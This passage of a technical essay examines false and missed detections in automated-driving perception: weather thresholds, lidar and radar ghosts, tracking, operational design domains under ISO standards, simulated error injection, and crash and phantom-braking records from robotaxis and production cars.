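With 100 images, this means R can be at most 19.2%. The margin below 20% allows for the limited sample. The rule guarantees the 20% limit on average if new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images.

On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. It exceeded the 20% limit on misses in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather reduced misses to between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a larger driving dataset, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Night thresholds brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

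Poor visibility lowers the scores of real objects until they overlap with those of false boxes, so no single threshold can separate the two groups well. The detector used weights trained on general photographs, and the test used single frames from one sensor, so a car with a specialised detector and lidar should do better. But the experiment is still strong evidence against choosing one threshold on clear days and using it everywhere. Taylor and colleagues also cite an earlier detector that Oksuz and colleagues trained on one set of driving images and tested on another. It missed 58.1% of the objects, but only 13.2% of its detections were wrong.

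### Ghosts in lidar and radar

Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, assuming the light travelled in a straight line. If a pulse hits a shop window 6 metres away, bounces to a pedestrian 3 metres from the glass and returns along the same path, it has travelled 9 metres each way. The lidar therefore places a point 9 metres away in the original direction, 3 metres behind the glass. Enough of these points form a mirror image of the pedestrian inside the shop.

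Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost-FWL*, tested a lidar detector on 102 frames recorded near glass. With two standard ways of processing the returns, the detector identified 67.9% and 75.8% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians. The rate fell to 1.34% when the team used the full waveform, a record of how the returning light varies over time, to recognise and remove ghosts. The scenes were chosen for their glass, so the high rates don't describe ordinary driving. Commercial lidars don't usually provide the full waveform, and the team had to build its own system to extract it. The team also warns that more sensitive lidars have a longer range but pick up more of these weak reflections.

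A mirrored pedestrian has the shape of a real one, so this input may be completely familiar to the detector. An OoD detector that uses only the object's shape would be unlikely to flag it. The position is wrong, and detecting that requires other evidence, such as the location of the glass.

Radar has a similar problem with many more surfaces. Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021), in *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, explain that far more surfaces in traffic act as flat for radar than for a camera or lidar, because automotive radar waves are about 4 millimetres long. A wall that scatters light can therefore reflect radar almost like a mirror. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) trained a model to recognise the ghost objects these reflections create. The model found 56% of the labelled ghosts (recall), and about 53% of its ghost detections matched a label (precision).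 Some of the others were ghosts that nobody had labelled, so the true precision is probably somewhat higher. Still, a filter that deleted everything this model flagged might also delete real cyclists.

Spray and exhaust are physically present in front of the sensor, but they aren't solid. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), lidar detectors reported objects within clouds of spray, more often at higher speeds. The spray could also hide the vehicle that produced it, so the same cloud could cause both a false detection and a missed vehicle. Camera detectors produced small false boxes around the rear lights and sometimes missed vehicles, especially at night.

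Exhaust gas condenses in cold weather and forms dense clusters of lidar points, often at traffic lights and crossings. In *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2022) separated these clusters from solid objects using the gas's low reflectivity and its position above the ground. On 1,380 scans recorded in a city, their method found about 75% of the exhaust points, and 92% of the points it marked were exhaust. That test used correct vehicle boxes from human labels. On a different dataset, replacing the human labels with a detector's boxes lowered both figures, so a detector's errors can weaken a method meant to check its output.

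### What tracking does to a false object

Trackers can filter out brief errors by requiring several detections before they confirm an object. Suppose a tracker requires detections in three out of five frames. If a random false box appears at a given spot in 10% of frames, independently each time, it has about a 0.9% chance of passing. A real pedestrian detected in 90% of frames passes 99% of the time. But a reflection that the detector reports in 70% of frames passes 84% of the time in the first five frames alone. Glass and spray tend to produce the same error repeatedly, so requiring more frames filters out these errors much less effectively than random noise.

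A ghost can also move convincingly. If a pedestrian walks away from the road towards a shop window, the reflection appears to walk from inside the shop towards the road. The tracker estimates a reasonable walking speed, and the prediction step may then extend the path into the car's lane. Ikeda and colleagues warn that ghosts can pass through tracking and lead to false predictions of movement. Once the tracker has confirmed the object, a component that fills in missing detections can maintain the track after the reflection has gone, as described in the first section.

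Past frames can also help identify a false object. Piroli and colleagues record where exhaust clouds have recently been and use this to recognise clouds that have drifted away from the vehicle. They keep each detection for 150 time steps, or 7.5 seconds at their sensor's 20 scans per second. The method works because it models how exhaust behaves, whereas a general tracker mainly checks whether something keeps appearing.

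Waiting for more frames also takes time. At ten frames per second, three consecutive detections take at least 0.2 seconds from the first to the third, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car had less than 0.9 seconds for everything before full braking. A stricter tracker would reduce phantom braking but delay braking for a real pedestrian.

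### Whether scale solves the problem

One could reasonably object that all this describes small models with short class lists, and that larger training sets and foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) will leave few objects unfamiliar. There is good evidence that errors on standard tests have fallen a long way. On one part of Fishyscapes, a benchmark of unusual objects in street scenes, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that a check based on softmax confidence wrongly flags 10.36% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the unusual ones, while the new method wrongly flags 0.06%. This improvement comes from methods designed for the task, however, and does not isolate the effect of scale.

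The results of Ilyas and colleagues are closer to a test of broad training. Open-vocabulary detectors learn from large collections of images and text and can search for any object named in a prompt. One such detector, with no special training on road hazards, scored an average precision of 48.5 on RoadObstacle. Average precision measures, from 0 to 100, how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false boxes. The ordinary street-scene detector scored 11.3 in a separate evaluation with the same protocol. Broad training very probably helps, but someone has to write the prompt, and nobody can list every unknown object in advance.

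The type of training matters too. Ilyas and colleagues trained a fairly small detector on synthetic unusual objects, and it scored 48.8, about the same as the open-vocabulary detector. They found that label quality mattered more than the number or kind of synthetic objects. On the more varied RoadAnomaly images, their best detector reached only 29.4.

Foundation models for driving also make errors about familiar things. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested models that produce both a written account of the scene and a driving action. With a nearby pedestrian in the lane, the hallucination rate was 49.6% for ORION, 18.8% for Alpamayo R1 and 17.0% for Alpamayo 1.5. With a stopped car blocking the road, both Alpamayo models had a rate of zero wherever the benchmark reports one. When the stopped car was nearby but not in the way, their rates were 34.5% and 21.7%, mostly because the models invented actions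 for a real vehicle, such as saying that it was overtaking, so the rates cover more than phantom objects. Pedestrians and stopped cars are common, so more examples of unusual objects would not be enough to remove these errors.

Scale probably makes unfamiliar objects less common, which improves safety. If unfamiliar objects cause one serious perception error per million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will have two such errors a week. If better training makes these errors ten times rarer, the fleet will have one every five weeks, but if the fleet then grows tenfold, it will be back to two a week. The remaining errors will tend to involve objects with few or no examples in the test data, so engineers will have little evidence about how confident the model will be when it encounters them.

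## Specifying the scope and testing its edges

Testing how a car behaves at the edge of its designed scope requires a written definition of that scope. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, give "urban driving" as an example of a description that people can read but engineers cannot act on. They find fully formal models impractical in many cases and recommend a structured, machine-readable list of parameters.

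### Limits that the car can measure

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is the international standard for describing an ODD. It divides operating conditions into scenery (such as roads and signs), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and moving elements (including other traffic and the car itself). Every attribute needs an objective measurement, so "light rain", for example, becomes rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour. One limit can depend on another, so a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain.

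The scope should also cover the state of the sensors. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) includes the car's speed, computing capability and sensing capability among the ODD conditions. The table shows a scope for an invented Level 3 motorway feature. The rain and speed limits are examples from ISO 34503, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Item | Limit | How the car checks it | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
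| Road | Approved motorways | Position on a map | Ask the driver to take over before the motorway ends |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h | Rain sensor | Ask the driver to take over |
| Speed | 70 km/h dry, 40 km/h in rain | Wheel speed and rain sensor | Slow down |
| Named objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals | Object list | Predict their movement and keep clear |
| Other objects | Anything solid over 15 cm high in the lane | Obstacle points and occupancy grid | Brake or steer round it, whatever it is |
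| Camera | At least 95% of the lens clear | Blockage check | Slow down and ask the driver to take over; stop if nobody responds |

Under the row for other objects, the car must handle the sofa from the earlier sections, even though its detector has no class for sofas. Testers can also use the row to decide what to put on the track.

Under ISO 34503, the car should forecast an exit from the ODD early enough to respond. If the driver gets 10 seconds to take over, a car at 70 km/h travels 194 metres in that time, so it has to make the request at least that far before the motorway ends. This is easy with a map, but a cloudburst comes without such warning. The car must therefore be able to drive safely for a while in rain heavier than its limit, and engineers have to test that as well. They also have to allow for measurement error. If the limit is 2.5 mm/h and the rain sensor can be wrong by 0.5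 mm/h, the car should respond at a reading of 2.0 mm/h.

Tests should cover driving inside the ODD, crossing its boundary and being outside it. For the rain limit of 2.5 mm/h, testers could drive in rain of 2 mm/h, then increase the rain past the limit, and finally try to switch the feature on at 4 mm/h, which the car should not allow.

Software can compare the written limits with the current situation. ASAM (2025), an association that develops automotive standards, publishes a common format for describing both. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates such descriptions into logical formulas, which a solver checks. In its parking example, the space must be longer than 12 metres and on a curve. A space on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane is excluded if it has a puddle or snow. The solver correctly rejects a snowy 13-metre space on the shoulder.

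However, the solver does not verify the input "snow-covered". If the camera software wrongly reports dry asphalt, the same space passes the ODD check, so a hallucination can cause errors in the check as well as in the driving.

### Two different boundaries

People define an ODD by weather, roads and traffic, but a perception model learns from pixels or lidar points. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the two as conceptually different distributions. Two drives at the same rainfall can produce very different images if one has low sun on wet asphalt.

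In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) examined 12,212 synthetic training images for a system that detects runways during landing. Judged by the aircraft's position and angle, only about 64% were inside the operational design domain (ODD). The team trained a detector on only the images inside the ODD and tested it on 2,212 other images. It made an error on 20.2% of them.

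A check that rejected test images outside the ODD removed 20.5% of all images, 4.6% on which the detector was wrong and 15.9% on which it was right. About 22% of the rejected images therefore contained an error, hardly more than in the whole set, so being outside the ODD barely predicted errors in this test. Limits on fog or darkness might well predict errors better than limits on camera angle, but that would need testing. Adding two checks, one for unusual images and one for unusual activity inside the model, raised the share of errors caught to about half, but the three checks together also needlessly rejected 31% of all images.

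On the road, the two boundaries give four combinations:

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A car ahead on a dry motorway | A sofa in the lane, or a British road sign that is missing from German training images |
| Outside the ODD | A snowy road, if the training images include snow but the maker does not permit driving in it | A Chinese road sign in front of a car built for Europe |

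The Chinese sign example comes from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They contrast it with a rare sign that is inside the ODD but appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it.

The top right cell is the most dangerous because the sofa breaks no ODD limit, so the car keeps driving even if the detector misses or mislabels it. An input outside the ODD at least has a specified response, and the car can often detect from its map or rain sensor that it has left the ODD. Cases in the bottom left cell mainly reduce availability, because the car has to stop driving in conditions that its perception might handle.

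*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore requires the system around a model to ensure that inputs are both within the ODD and in-distribution. On a public road, the system can't prevent the camera from seeing objects like the sofa, so in practice it must meet the in-distribution requirement by detecting unfamiliar inputs and responding safely.

### What the two standards require

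The process in ISO 21448 starts with a specification and a list of hazards. Engineers then look for the triggering conditions described in the second section. In ISO's example, a car applies emergency braking on a motorway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The trigger might be the sign's position on a bend.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A sofa in the lane is an unknown hazardous scenario if no engineer has thought of it. Once a tester puts a sofa on a track and the car fails to brake, the scenario becomes a known hazardous one. If the engineers fix the problem and the car passes repeated tests, it becomes a known, non-hazardous scenario. The engineers can also restrict the function or have the car hand control to the driver.

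Engineers can test known scenarios directly, but they can only search for unknown ones, for example with long road tests or unusual combinations of conditions, and estimate how much risk remains. ISO 21448 calls the tolerable level of risk an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is the test result that would be evidence of meeting that criterion, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The standard also covers monitoring after the car is on sale, when some of the unknown scenarios will occur.

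ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI components. Under it, the model must have safety requirements that limit its output insufficiencies, such as phantom or missed objects. Engineers must also manage each dataset throughout its life, analyse what it lacks and trace data requirements back to safety requirements. The results go into an assurance argument, a structured set of claims with evidence for each, which the company must re-evaluate periodically while the cars are in use.

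ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. A company could therefore follow the whole process and still build a poor detector, so a reviewer has to judge the argument itself. ISO published the document in December 2024 and already lists it for revision.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for Level 3 systems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles, including the danger that a slow model delays steering, and finds the solutions in both standards incomplete for such models.

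### From a stop sign to the evidence

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for a camera system that detects traffic signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts with how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. From this and the car's braking ability, he derives three requirements for the model:

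1. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement shows how hard it is to write a checkable limit. It could refer to the model's confidence, but it probably means that at least 99% of frames must be free of false stop signs, since the first requirement is also stated as a share of frames. At ten frames per second, this would still allow a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car would need several detections before braking.

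The first requirement has a gap too. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, the camera records roughly 60 frames while the car covers the last 80 metres. A model could reach 95% by missing a few frames of every sign, or by missing every twentieth sign in every frame. Only the second pattern would cause the car to drive through a junction without stopping, so engineers should set a limit on missed signs as well as missed frames.

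Hawkins next converts the three requirements into a single score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Here the score also reflects how accurately the model places its boxes. The model must reach it across several levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction. He warns that engineers have to justify the threshold against all three original requirements. For example, a detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the other 10% and produces no false boxes scores 0.90, which meets the threshold even though the detector fails the original 95% requirement.

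The training data then has its own requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's camera, show only signs in use on UK roads, and have boxes around the whole sign even where something hides part of it. They must also include equal numbers of each sign and every viable combination of conditions. The available dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Checking it against the requirements led to several changes:

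- The team removed signs that do not apply in the UK. This cannot supply British signs that Germany doesn't have, which would need new images.
- Warning signs for particular wild animals were too rare, so the team merged them into one class. It also discarded surplus speed-limit signs.
- There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones and checked a random sample of them.

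Full coverage would be difficult even for this simplified list of conditions. Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, while the dataset averages about 1,200 images per class. Some combinations may be impossible, but the images for many of the others would have to be synthetic.

People who did not develop the model prepare a separate dataset for the final tests, with extreme conditions and difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze is simulated fog added to the images, so a car cannot yet check whether conditions are within that limit. Someone would first have to convert the haze level to visibility in metres and confirm the result in real fog.

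If the model isn't good enough in dense fog, the team can improve the data or the design. Hawkins also allows the team to renegotiate the requirement so that the car only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. This is a legitimate way to make the car safer, provided the car can measure fog and respond before it exceeds that level.

### What 3,000 successes can show

Suppose a car passes 3,000 stop signs and detects them all. If it has the same probability p of missing each sign, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

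(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

If the failure rate were above about one in 1,000, the car would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, the car would need about three million signs without a failure.

Test trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are video frames and each sign appears in 60 of them, the test covers only 50 signs. A branch that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next, so it is safer to use n = 50, which gives an upper limit of 5.8%.

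The bound also applies only to the conditions the test sampled. Suppose all 3,000 signs were in dry daylight, and 1% of the signs the car will meet are behind heavy spray. The test did not include spray, so the failure rate there could be as high as 100%. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the 0.1% bound. If nobody has thought of a condition, how often the car will meet it is also unknown.

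Random sampling from real traffic helps because rare conditions can then appear in the test. The bound would apply to the average over that traffic, but not to each condition within it. If one sign in 10,000 has an unusual design that the car always misses, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them. Conformal prediction, a method for setting error limits from calibration data, also guarantees only an average, and only if new data resemble the calibration data. If the maker retrains the model, the 3,000 successes apply only to the previous version.

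### Whether a scope can exclude the unknown

Nobody can list everything that might appear on a road, and ASAM accepts that no list of ODD attributes can be exhaustive. But it argues that an ODD can still be complete relative to a chosen list, if every attribute on the list has a clear boundary between inside and outside. A maker can then name what it permits and exclude everything else, without having to imagine what that might include.

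Listing only what is permitted works well for some attributes. The parking rules of Rafie and colleagues exclude puddles and snow but don't mention ice, so an icy space on the shoulder would pass. If the rules instead permitted only dry and damp surfaces, they would exclude ice, spilled oil and anything else the engineers had not considered. The same approach suits roads, speeds and hours of operation, which the car can measure directly.

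Specifying the scope works much less well for objects. Under ISO 34503, naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the maker explicitly excludes it, so a scope that permits a particular motorway also permits a sofa lying on it. Waymo's recalls have involved ordinary objects such as gates and chains, which any city service area contains.

The maker could reverse this default and permit only roads free of unlisted objects. This might affect who is to blame if the car hits a sofa, but it would not prevent the crash. The car would leave its ODD as soon as the sofa appeared, but it could respond only if it detected the sofa, which its detector may fail to do. Even if it did detect the sofa, it might not have time to hand over to the driver. If the sofa becomes visible at 100 metres, a car at 70 km/h reaches it in about 5 seconds, half the time the driver has to take over in the example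 above.

So excluding the unknown from the scope helps only where the car can recognise that something is excluded and has time to act. For objects, it is better to require the car to respond to anything solid, as in the table, and to add a check for unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect list of permitted objects would not stop phantom braking, because the list would include pedestrians and the car could still brake for one that isn't there.

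## Finding out which false perceptions cause harm

A car can brake for a shadow without anyone getting hurt, while another false perception that lasts just as long can kill someone. Engineers need to know which errors to fix first, but causing errors deliberately on public roads would be too dangerous. That leaves simulations, which use artificial traffic but let engineers know the cause of every crash, and records from real roads, where engineers often have to guess what caused a crash.

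### Injecting errors at a simulated crossing

Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car that has to cross a one-way street at an intersection without signals. The car starts about 250 metres from the intersection. Five vehicles with right of way approach along the other street, accelerating to at most 54 km/h. The car's control software predicts when the intersection will be empty, chooses the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap.

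The simulator holds the true position of every vehicle. The team made this information more realistic by removing whatever the car could not see and adding ordinary sensor error. In 8,695 of the 18,356 runs, the baseline group, the control software received the resulting description unchanged. In the other 9,661, a separate module could inject errors into the description before the software received it. Both groups had the ordinary sensor error, so any difference in collisions should come from the injected errors.

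The table shows how the collision odds changed for each type of error. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice the baseline odds.

| Injected error | Change to the information | Odds ratio for a collision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | Removes one crossing vehicle | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) |
| Blind region | Removes all vehicles in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) |
| Angular drift | Rotates vehicle positions by 5° to 25° | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) |
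| Phantom vehicle | Adds a vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) |
| Latency | Delays the information by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) |
| Linear drift | Multiplies every vehicle's distance from the intersection by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) |

The odds ratio for all injected errors together was 3.09. The published odds and their standard error imply that about 1.3% of baseline runs ended in a collision, compared with just under 4% of runs with the module on. Because collisions were rare, the odds ratios are close to ratios of collision rates.

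The two errors that removed vehicles were the most dangerous. If the software has no record of an approaching vehicle, the car can drive into a gap that doesn't exist. A phantom vehicle makes a free gap look occupied. This can still lead to a collision, presumably because the car changes its speed to reach a different gap and then hits a real vehicle.

Linear drift was the only type without a statistically significant effect on collisions. This result is weak evidence that linear drift is safe, because the team tested it in only about 500 runs and the confidence interval extends to almost three times the baseline odds. Linear drift still reduced the smallest distance between the car and the nearest crossing vehicle by an average of 1.52 metres, from a baseline of 8.62 metres. Nascimento and colleagues interpret this as a hidden loss of safety margin that might cause collisions in tighter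 traffic.

The distance results need more caution than the collision results. The team set the probability of an error to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. For about half of the runs, the module made one random draw at the start, and the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. The five probabilities average 18.2%, so about four in five of these runs should have contained no injected error. Yet across all of these runs, the smallest distance was on average 1.73 metres shorter than in the baseline. If the error-free runs matched the baseline, the smallest distance in the others would have to be about 9.5 metres shorter on average (1.73 ÷ 0.182), which is more than the entire baseline distance.

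So either the errors occurred more often than these settings imply, or the two groups of runs also differed in some other way. Nascimento and colleagues say future studies should report how many errors were actually activated. Until someone checks this, the loss of distance is poor evidence about linear drift or any other type of error.

The odds of a collision followed the probability settings more closely. They did not differ significantly from the baseline at 1% and 5%, but were 2.36 times as high at 10%, 3.47 times at 25% and 8.53 times at 50%. The ratios in the table average over all five settings and include many runs with little or no error, so a phantom vehicle that appears and stays is probably more dangerous than its ratio of 2.23 suggests.

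### How far the simulated ranking applies

The order in the table depends heavily on the layout of this one crossing, where all the traffic came from the left. Rotating the vehicles' positions 25° to the right raised the collision odds to 7.23 times the baseline, higher than the average for missed vehicles. None of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect.

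The effect also depended on which vehicle the error involved. The team pooled missed and phantom vehicles for this comparison. Errors involving the first crossing vehicle raised the odds to 6.09 times the baseline, while errors involving the third lowered them to 0.24 times. The third-vehicle errors probably happened to steer the car towards a safer gap, and different starting positions would probably change the result.

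The driving model was also deliberately simple. It only checked for gaps in traffic, and the team has not yet tested how filtering over time or detection confidence would affect the results. The module could switch an intermittent error on or off every 14.5 milliseconds, and a tracker like those described earlier would probably remove some of these flickers. It would do much less against errors that lasted the whole run, which were already more dangerous, with 3.86 times the baseline odds compared with 2.34 times for intermittent errors.

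The scenario has no traffic behind the car, which is its most important omission for phantom braking. A phantom vehicle could make the car brake hard, but nothing could hit it from behind. A run could also end with the car waiting indefinitely because it found no safe gap, and this did not count as a collision. On a real road, a car that stays stopped may be a serious hazard. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether phantom objects are less dangerous than missed ones in general.

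The method is still useful because a manufacturer can inject the same errors into its own control software and add following traffic, but the ratios should not go into a safety case for another car.

### Robotaxis struck from behind

Road records appear to give the opposite ranking. In *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, Cummings and Bauchwitz studied crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California. Land Line reports that more than 200 of these crashes happened between December 2021 and November 2023, and that in nearly half, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. Cummings attributes about half of all the crashes to cars detecting objects that did not exist, nearly a third to unexpected behaviour by other vehicles, and only 10% to cars failing to detect real objects.

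These figures could be compatible with the simulation, which estimates how dangerous an error is once it occurs. A crash count also depends on how often the error occurs, so phantom objects could cause more crashes than missed objects by being much more common. Real roads also have traffic behind the car.

But the 50% figure depends on knowing why each car braked, and a rear-end crash does not establish that. The car may have braked for a red light, a real pedestrian who then stepped back onto the kerb, or a phantom object. It may also have detected a real vehicle correctly but wrongly predicted that it would pull out. A short crash description could read much the same in all these cases.

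In the Center for Auto Safety's interview *Missy Cummings*, Cummings and the hosts discuss how the study combined records from two California agencies with federal crash reports and mileage data. The hosts also suggest that the many rear-end crashes point to cars stopping for things that are not there. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but these forms, written descriptions and mileage totals do not include the object list that the planner used, which is needed to identify a phantom object.

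Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is also difficult because a high share of rear-end crashes does not necessarily mean a high rate per mile. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars appear to have about twice the rear-end collision rate of cars driven by people. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), an earlier analysis of Californian data, found that the car was struck from behind in 73% of crashes in automated mode. A car that rarely causes other kinds of crash will have a large share of rear-end crashes even if other drivers hit it less often than they hit other cars.

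*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It included only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and excluded those on motorways.

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
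| Struck from behind in a two-vehicle crash | 13 | 96,452 |
| Share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Rate per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Waymo's share is almost twice the human share, but its rate is 40% lower. The 95% interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.35 to 1.03, which barely includes equal rates and excludes a Waymo rate twice the human rate.

This is strong evidence against the claim of a doubled rate for Waymo, though not for Cruise or Zoox, because the study calculated rates only for Waymo. It also puts a rough upper limit on how often phantom braking causes these crashes. Even if it caused all 13, the rate would be one per 3.8 million miles. The true rate is probably lower, since some of those cars must have stopped for ordinary reasons, but the study doesn't show how much lower.

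### What a crash report leaves out

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or the more advanced driver-assistance systems. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the resulting database as the only national archive for tracking the safety of self-driving vehicles. The database is mainly meant to help NHTSA find defects and enforce recalls. It does not include miles driven, though Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

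The IIHS study shows how much work the database needs before researchers can use it. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records and removed duplicates to get 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because, for example, a person was driving or the incident was not really a crash. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police.

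The three researchers made that judgment from written descriptions. Nearly all had parts blacked out, some were blacked out completely, and phrases such as "minor damage" could mean many things. The researchers coded each case separately, accepted a result if two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. This is a sensible way to decide whether a bumper was badly damaged, but agreement between readers would be much less informative about whether a vehicle had perceived a phantom object, because they would all be guessing from the same few sentences.

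The recorded speed does little to show whether a false perception contributed to a crash. The self-driving car was stationary before impact in 429 of the 736 crashes (58%), but the database does not show how long it had been stopped or why, so a car that stopped for a nonexistent pedestrian can have the same recorded speed of zero as one waiting at a red light.

A crash also falls under the reporting rule if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Teoh and colleagues recommend also recording the mode immediately before impact. In June 2025 the regulator raised the damage threshold for reports, so a later fall in reported minor rear-end crashes may reflect the new rule rather than better cars.

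A crash database contains no entry for a phantom stop on an empty road. If a car brakes for nothing 1,000 times and someone hits it once, the database records one event. An engineer needs the other 999 to estimate how often the error happens and to work out what made that one stop dangerous.

The most useful addition to crash reports for studying perception would be a few fields from the kind of log described in the second section, covering the last seconds before braking. Without them, crash reports can reveal a suspicious pattern of braking but can rarely show that a hallucination caused it.

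### Tesla's sudden slowdowns

Drivers' complaints include events without a crash, so they fill part of this gap. The US regulator's inquiry into phantom braking in Teslas, PE22002, covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It examined unexpected slowing while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged, all of which required a supervising driver. It did not cover automatic emergency braking, or the crashes in poor visibility that a later section discusses.

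NHTSA opened the inquiry in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, nearly all from Tesla's own records. In a typical event, a car travelling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in its lane slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

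The severity of braking varies widely within that range. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², roughly what a driver might use approaching a junction. Losing 20 mph in one second is almost 9 m/s², close to the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road.

Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Tesla's data also showed behaviour that partly matched the timing of the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Together these suggest that the software sometimes mistook shadows for obstacles. A shadow produces no radar echo, so a car with radar would have had a measurement that contradicted the camera. But the timing does not prove that dropping radar caused the behaviour, since other software changes at the same time could have had a similar effect, and radar can produce false objects of its own. The summary does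 not include the contents of the cars' object lists.

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often the problem occurred. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the inquiry in February 2022, and IEEE Spectrum reports that it had 758 by May. The agency notes that complaints tended to coincide with publicity, including the opening of the inquiry. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, though some drivers may have stopped reporting the problem.

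The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but said that this did not rule out a safety defect and that it could take further action. The absence of crashes among so many reports is good evidence that these slowdowns were seldom dangerous. The same false perception could still be dangerous in a driverless car, where nobody can press the accelerator, or in a car that responds by stopping.

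### Emergency braking and full stops

Harder braking has a worse safety record. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because a fault in the front-camera software could make the collision-avoidance system brake suddenly. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 376 complaints and other reports, four crashes in which a following vehicle hit the Hyundai, and four alleged injuries. General Motors had earlier recalled nearly 56,000 trucks over a similar camera problem, after 234 complaints, four crashes and three minor injuries.

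Hyundai had about one crash per 94 reports and General Motors one per 59, while Tesla had none in about 25,900. The exact ratios mean little, because the companies may have collected reports in different ways and drivers are more likely to report an event that ended in a crash. But the difference is in the expected direction, because emergency braking is designed to slow the car as much as possible.

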